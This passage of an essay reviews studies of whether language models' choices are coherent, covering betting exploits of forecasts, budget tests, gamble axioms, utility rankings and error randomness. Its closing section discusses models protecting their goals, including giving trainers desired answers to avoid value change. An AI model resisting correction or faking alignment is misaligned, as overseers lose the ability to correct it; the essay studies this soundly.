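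That goal could still be a terrible one, as Andrews stresses. A model that always gave its users the worst available investment would pass. The experimenter also has to decide what counts as a single agent, since the same model can answer as a weather forecaster in one conversation and an economist in the next. Andrews suggests fixing one role for each batch of questions and requiring consistency only within it. If rewording a question changes the model's answer, that still counts as a violation. The experimenter needs to set these rules beforehand, because otherwise a defender could excuse any contradiction by assigning the two answers to different roles.

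### Probabilities that a trader can exploit

The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of stated probabilities is coherent exactly when no combination of bets at those odds guarantees a loss. Suppose a model gives a 50% chance of rain tomorrow and a 60% chance of rain with strong wind. A trader buys a 25-cent ticket from the model that pays 50 cents if it rains, and sells the model a 30-cent ticket that pays 50 cents if it rains with strong wind. The trader is 5 cents ahead and can't lose this money later, because the first ticket pays whenever the second does. Andrews scores incoherence by the largest guaranteed profit per dollar of bets, which is 5 cents here.

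Andrews, Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper found in 2025 that people could exploit language models through bets against their probabilities and money pumps against their circular preferences. That year, Paleka and colleagues found substantial contradictions between models' related forecasts, even when the models reasoned at length before answering. Models with more consistent forecasts also tended to be more accurate.

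Chandak and colleagues then trained a model to forecast events accurately, and its contradictions on the same tests became smaller even though they hadn't trained it to be consistent. This is good evidence for one part of the coherence argument, that training for success can remove incoherence as a side effect. But forecasts are a special case because perfectly accurate forecasts can't contradict one another, so training for accuracy also pushes towards consistency. Training doesn't similarly make a model's goals consistent with one another unless it happens to reward that.

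Coherent forecasts may not guide a model's decisions either. In another study that Andrews describes, Yamin and colleagues asked models for probabilities and decisions, and the stated probabilities did not fully explain the decisions. Andrews knows of no study that has tested whether a model's choices fit one set of beliefs and one utility function together.

### Budgets and assigned roles

In 2023, Chen and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to divide budgets in tasks about risk, time, sharing and food. Its average CCEI, which measures how closely choices satisfy GARP, was above 0.997 in all four areas, higher than people's scores. Andrews points out that each task involved only two goods and relatively few budgets, though a model could easily answer a much longer and harder test.

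In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) ran similar tests on four newer models. In each of 25 rounds, a model divided 100 points between two accounts with different exchange rates. In the risk task, only one account would pay out, as in Choi and colleagues' experiment. In the sharing task, one account belonged to the model and the other to a stranger. The researchers repeated each set of 25 rounds 100 times.

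| | Average CCEI, risk | Average CCEI, sharing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.980 | 0.994 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.953 | 0.968 |
| People in comparable experiments | 0.881 to 0.980 | 0.860 to 0.967 |

Simulated random choosers scored significantly lower than all four models, so the models were not choosing at random. But a model could also pass the test by following a very simple rule, such as always putting all 100 points into the account with the better exchange rate. Each question came with the conversation so far, so a model could read its earlier answers and repeat whatever rule it had used. The scores of Llama and Qwen fell when the researchers put all 25 questions into one prompt, and also when the models had to pick from a list of 21 ways to divide the points. Rounding may explain some of the second fall, since the list allowed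 only multiples of five.

The evidence is mixed on whether giving a model a role changes how consistent its choices are. Wang and colleagues told models to answer as people of a certain gender, age, education, ethnicity or occupation, and none of these roles significantly changed any model's CCEI. Wen (2025), whose work Andrews summarises, found that roles such as "economist" or "biotechnology expert" made models satisfy GARP much less often. Differences in the models and prompts may explain the conflicting results. In Wang and colleagues' study, roles did change what the models chose in games about sharing and risk. So one sentence in the prompt can change the goal that a model's choices fit, even if those choices remain consistent within each conversation.

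### Gambles, reasoning and fear

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models meet the conditions behind expected utility: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. To test completeness, for example, they asked models to choose between $100 today and $105 tomorrow, then swapped the order of the options. A model failed if it refused to compare them or if its answer depended on the order. To test continuity, they offered a sure $20 or a gamble between $30 and $10, and raised the chance of winning $30 from 0 to 100% in steps of five percentage points. A model passed if it switched only once.

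Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering met these conditions more often than models that answered at once, across different model families and sizes. But some of the tests were easy. The prompts for continuity and independence included an instruction to maximise money. One independence question offered a choice between a 67% chance of $30 and a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases, so a model could pass by recognising that $30 is more than $20. People's violations of independence usually occur in harder cases, where one option is certain and the other offers a larger prize at a small risk. Passing the easy version shows that a model can reliably follow a stated goal, but not that its preferences are consistent when the prompt doesn't include a goal.

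Tak and colleagues also offered gambles without stating a goal. With reasoning switched on, the small model Qwen-3-4B took a gamble almost exactly when its average payout was higher than the sure amount. For instance, a model following this pattern would take a 10% chance of $100 over a sure $5, because the gamble pays $10 on average. This pattern is much more specific than expected utility theory requires, because the theory allows any attitude to risk.

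When the prompt told the model to act afraid, it almost never gambled. Its score on the four conditions fell only modestly, so its choices were still nearly as coherent as before. But someone who had concluded from the first experiment that the model values every dollar equally would have mispredicted most of its choices in the second.

### Choices made in a single token

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, looked at the simplest choice a model can make, a one-token answer such as "A" or "B". Before producing a token, a model calculates a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. If the score for token i is uᵢ, the model produces that token with probability

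exp(uᵢ/τ) ÷ the sum of exp(uⱼ/τ) over all tokens j,

where τ, the temperature, controls how random the output is. This is the same formula as the logit model, which economists have used since the 1970s to describe people's choices. An agent would choose with these probabilities if it added random noise of a particular shape to each score and picked the highest total.

One-token choices therefore fit a model of noisy utility maximisation by construction. Suppose a model answers "A" 80% of the time and "B" 20% of the time at a temperature of 1. A gap of 1.39 between the scores produces these frequencies, because exp(1.39) is about 4. A different gap would fit any other frequencies, so a good fit on one menu is no evidence for the theory, as with quantal response equilibrium in a single game. The scores on one menu also can't rank A above B, B above C and C above A, because they are numbers.

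The theory can fail only if changing the prompt in a way that shouldn't matter changes an option's score relative to its rivals'. Buchanan and Foster tested this on 12 models that answered without reasoning first. Each question described two investment portfolios by their expected return and standard deviation, a measure of how widely the returns vary. When one portfolio had both a higher expected return and a lower standard deviation, it was always the more likely answer in every model. Rankings across different pairs rarely formed a circle, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A.

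The models did much worse on two other tests. In one, both options were the same portfolio under different labels, and a model scored 1 if it chose each label equally often and 0 if it always chose the same one. The other test added a third portfolio with worse return and risk than the other two. A model scored 1 if this left its odds of choosing one original portfolio over the other unchanged, and 0.5 if the odds changed threefold.

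| Model | Rankings without circles | Identical options | Irrelevant third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 1.000 | 0.269 | 0.763 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 |

The last two columns partly measure how decisive a model is. Buchanan and Foster estimate that the log of the odds between two portfolios is κ times the difference in their values, where a portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ has the value

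μ − β(σ² + μ²).

Here β measures aversion to risk and κ measures decisiveness. Suppose two portfolios have the same standard deviation but expected returns of 15% and 5%. According to the estimates, Llama 3.1 (8B) would choose the better one only about 58% of the time, while Gemma 4 would almost always choose it. Since Llama chooses almost at random, neither relevant nor irrelevant changes affect its choices much.

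We can roughly correct for this by dividing the shift in the log odds by κ. The irrelevant third portfolio then affects Gemma 4 about as much as 2 percentage points of expected return would, and Llama 3.1 (8B) about as much as 4. By this measure, it affects Gemma 4 less, even though Gemma 4 has the worst score in the last column and Llama 3.1 (8B) has the best.

Buchanan and Foster calculated the high scores for avoiding circles after asking each question in both orders and removing the effect of position. Suppose a model scores portfolio X 0.5 higher than Y, but also adds 1 to whichever option comes first. X is ahead by 1.5 when it comes first and behind by 0.5 when it comes second. The model usually picks the first option in both orders, but the corrected figure shows a steady preference for X. Someone who asks each question only once could therefore see much less consistency than the table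 suggests.

All 12 models were averse to risk, with β ranging from about 0.003 to 0.011. The least risk-averse models would usually choose a portfolio with an expected return of 12% and a standard deviation of 35% over one with an expected return of 6% and a standard deviation of 10%, and the most risk-averse would usually make the opposite choice. Buchanan and Foster also trained Llama 3.1 (8B) towards two different levels of risk aversion, one of them almost zero, and its choices matched both targets closely. Developers can therefore set how cautiously a model invests, and coherence doesn't favour one setting over another.

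### Rankings of hundreds of outcomes

The main evidence that larger models are more coherent comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and presented each pair in both orders. They then fitted an average utility and an amount of normally distributed noise for each outcome. The fitted values predicted held-out choices more accurately for larger models. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle (A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A), compared with the 25% expected from random answers.

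Larger models also valued gambles closer to the average utility of their outcomes. When the researchers asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest estimated utility more than 60% of the time. These results support the prediction, since any of the trends could have gone the other way. They don't show that the models' goals are good. GPT-4o's choices, for example, implied that it would give up roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

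In the same study, one trend was away from coherence. As models grew, their choices between money now and money later fitted hyperbolic discounting better and exponential discounting worse. Unlike an exponential discounter, a hyperbolic discounter can reverse its preference between two payments merely because time passes. Suppose a model values money n months away at 1/(1 + 0.1n) of its face value. It prefers $1,000 now to $1,050 next month, which is worth only about $955 to it. But it prefers $1,050 in 13 months to $1,000 in 12, because these are worth about $457 and $455. If it applies the same formula a year later, it will want to switch back, and a trader could charge it for both switches.

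Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, dispute that a single noisy ranking explains language models' choices. They asked seven models to compare 50 items in each of four areas: jokes, people a runaway car might hit, city populations and the half-lives of atoms. If a model used one ranking with the same kind of noise for every item, and chose A over B and B over C at least half the time each, it would choose A over C at least as often as it made either of those choices. The models violated this condition far more often than chance would explain, even when the wording and order of the questions stayed the same.

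This does not quite refute Mazeika and colleagues, because they let some outcomes have more noise than others. Suppose A is always worth 2 and B always worth 1, while C is worth 0 on average with a standard deviation of 10. A then beats B every time but beats C only 58% of the time, which violates the condition even though there is a single underlying ranking. Circular choices are harder to explain, because with independent bell-shaped noise the item with the higher average wins more often, so majority choices can't go in a circle, however much the noise differs. Yet GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

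Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model uses several rankings, each with some probability. Its majority choices can then form a cycle even if each ranking is consistent, like the votes of Alice, Bob and Carol's board. For the runaway car, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, and was 2.6 for human answers. Kalai and colleagues proved that more rankings make any record of choices easier to fit, but the mixture often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did. Some models needed several rankings even for city populations, where the answers express beliefs rather than values.

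*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tests whether language models' choices fit a single ranking of moral principles. Five models each responded to 12 sets of moral dilemmas, and the choices in 36 of the 60 sets fitted one ranking. GPT-5.2 did best, fitting a ranking in 10 of its 12 sets. Each set had one level of severity and one order of presentation, so a change in the model's priorities as the stakes rose can't explain the failures.

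Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether the preferences that Mazeika and colleagues found carry over to modified outcomes. If a model chooses A over B, it should also choose an improved version of A over B. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most attractive, and compared every version with 30 other statements. A model passed a comparison if improving the outcome never made the model less likely to choose it. Across 16 model configurations, the average pass rate was 59.5%. Models picked the better of two versions of the same outcome about 97% of the time, so the failures were not due to confusion about which was better.

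Larger models did not clearly pass more often. Without reasoning, the pass rate was 25.3% for GPT-5.4 Nano, 54.1% for the larger GPT-5.4 Mini and 41.3% for the full GPT-5.4. With reasoning, the rates rose to 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6%. The rate rose with reasoning in five of the six models tested both ways, but GLM-4.5's fell from 79.5% to 70.7%. Models were much less consistent about personal freedom and religion than about protecting life and species.

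A model can also pass, though, by always choosing the other statement, however attractive the outcome becomes, because its choices never move in the wrong direction. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, 80.1%, but its choices showed a reliable upward trend in only 58% of comparisons, the lowest share of any model. A version of GLM-4.5 without assistant training had the lowest pass rate, 10.1%, but showed such a trend in 87%. Ajayi and colleagues measured that version's exact probabilities, so even a tiny dip made it fail. These results cast doubt on the claim that coherence grows with size, but the pass rates don't reliably show which model is most coherent.

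### Whether errors become more random

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked a different question about how models fail. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and divided its errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one attempt to the next. A model that reliably pursued the wrong goal would have high bias and low variance. A model's error-incoherence is the share of its error that comes from variance.

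The random share of a model's error can rise even when both bias and variance fall. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 60 and a variance of 40, so 40% of its error is random. If a larger model has a squared bias of 5 and a variance of 15, 75% of its error is random, although its answers vary less.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, programming and questions about AI safety. The random share rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Harder tasks take longer, but this did not fully explain the rise, because longer attempts at the same question were more random than shorter ones despite similar accuracy. Telling models to reason for longer slightly reduced the random share in every model but Sonnet 4, perhaps because it gave them more chances to detect mistakes.

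As Qwen3 models grew, the share of their errors that was random fell on easy questions and tended to rise on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As these models grew, their consistent error (bias) fell faster than their random error (variance), so they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

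Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The tasks they studied had clear right answers and, in their view, training did not significantly reward anything else. They warn that if training rewards the wrong thing, consistent errors could instead dominate as models improve.

Randomness in this sense also differs from incoherence in the decision theorist's sense. If a model always makes the pizza diner's three swaps, a trader can take all its money even though its answers have no variance. Choosing randomly between two options it values equally would give a model high variance but lose it nothing. The study is therefore better evidence about how predictable a model's mistakes are than about whether it maximises expected utility.

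### Growing coherence and protected goals

Yudkowsky predicted that people would be unable to find the incoherence that remains in a sufficiently powerful machine. It is easy to find in the models these studies tested. When offered two nearly identical portfolios in both orders, many of them will predictably favour the same position, first or second, each time. A defender can reply that these models are not yet powerful enough, and more capable ones have appeared since. Without a threshold for "sufficiently powerful" set in advance, the failures don't refute the prediction.

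The evidence better supports the weaker prediction, that training pushes models towards coherence. Forecasting practice made forecasts more consistent, and reasoning before answering usually made choices more consistent. Larger models were more coherent in the study by Mazeika and colleagues, but not clearly so in the one by Ajayi and colleagues. Bales had expected coherence to develop mainly in situations that arise often and carry a serious risk of exploitation. Models do seem more consistent about money than about religion or personal freedom, but he didn't name these areas in advance, and different researchers tested them in different ways.

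People worry most about the prediction that a coherent machine will protect its goals. Mazeika and colleagues took pairs of outcomes, described a future in which a model's preference between them had reversed, and measured the value the model placed on that future. Larger models placed lower value on futures with big reversals. The researchers add that this doesn't show that current models actively resist having their values changed.

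A rationality thesis needs further assumptions to predict that a model will dislike having its preferences reversed. Suppose a model values one outcome at 10 and another at 4, and will later choose between them. Reversing its preference would lead it to choose an outcome worth 6 less by its present values. If the outcomes were worth 5 and 4, the loss would be only 1, so an expected-utility maximiser would dislike the first reversal more. But if someone else will make the later choice, the reversal causes no loss. A model that valued accepting corrections above either outcome would welcome the reversal and be just as coherent.

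For a model to give its trainers the answers they want so that they leave its goals alone, its goals would also have to extend beyond the training session, and it would have to believe that its answers affect how training changes it. Coherence implies neither condition. Experimenters could test the assumption about later choices by telling the model that a separate system will make those choices. If the model still disliked large reversals as much as before, the harm it expected from its own later choices would not explain the dislike.
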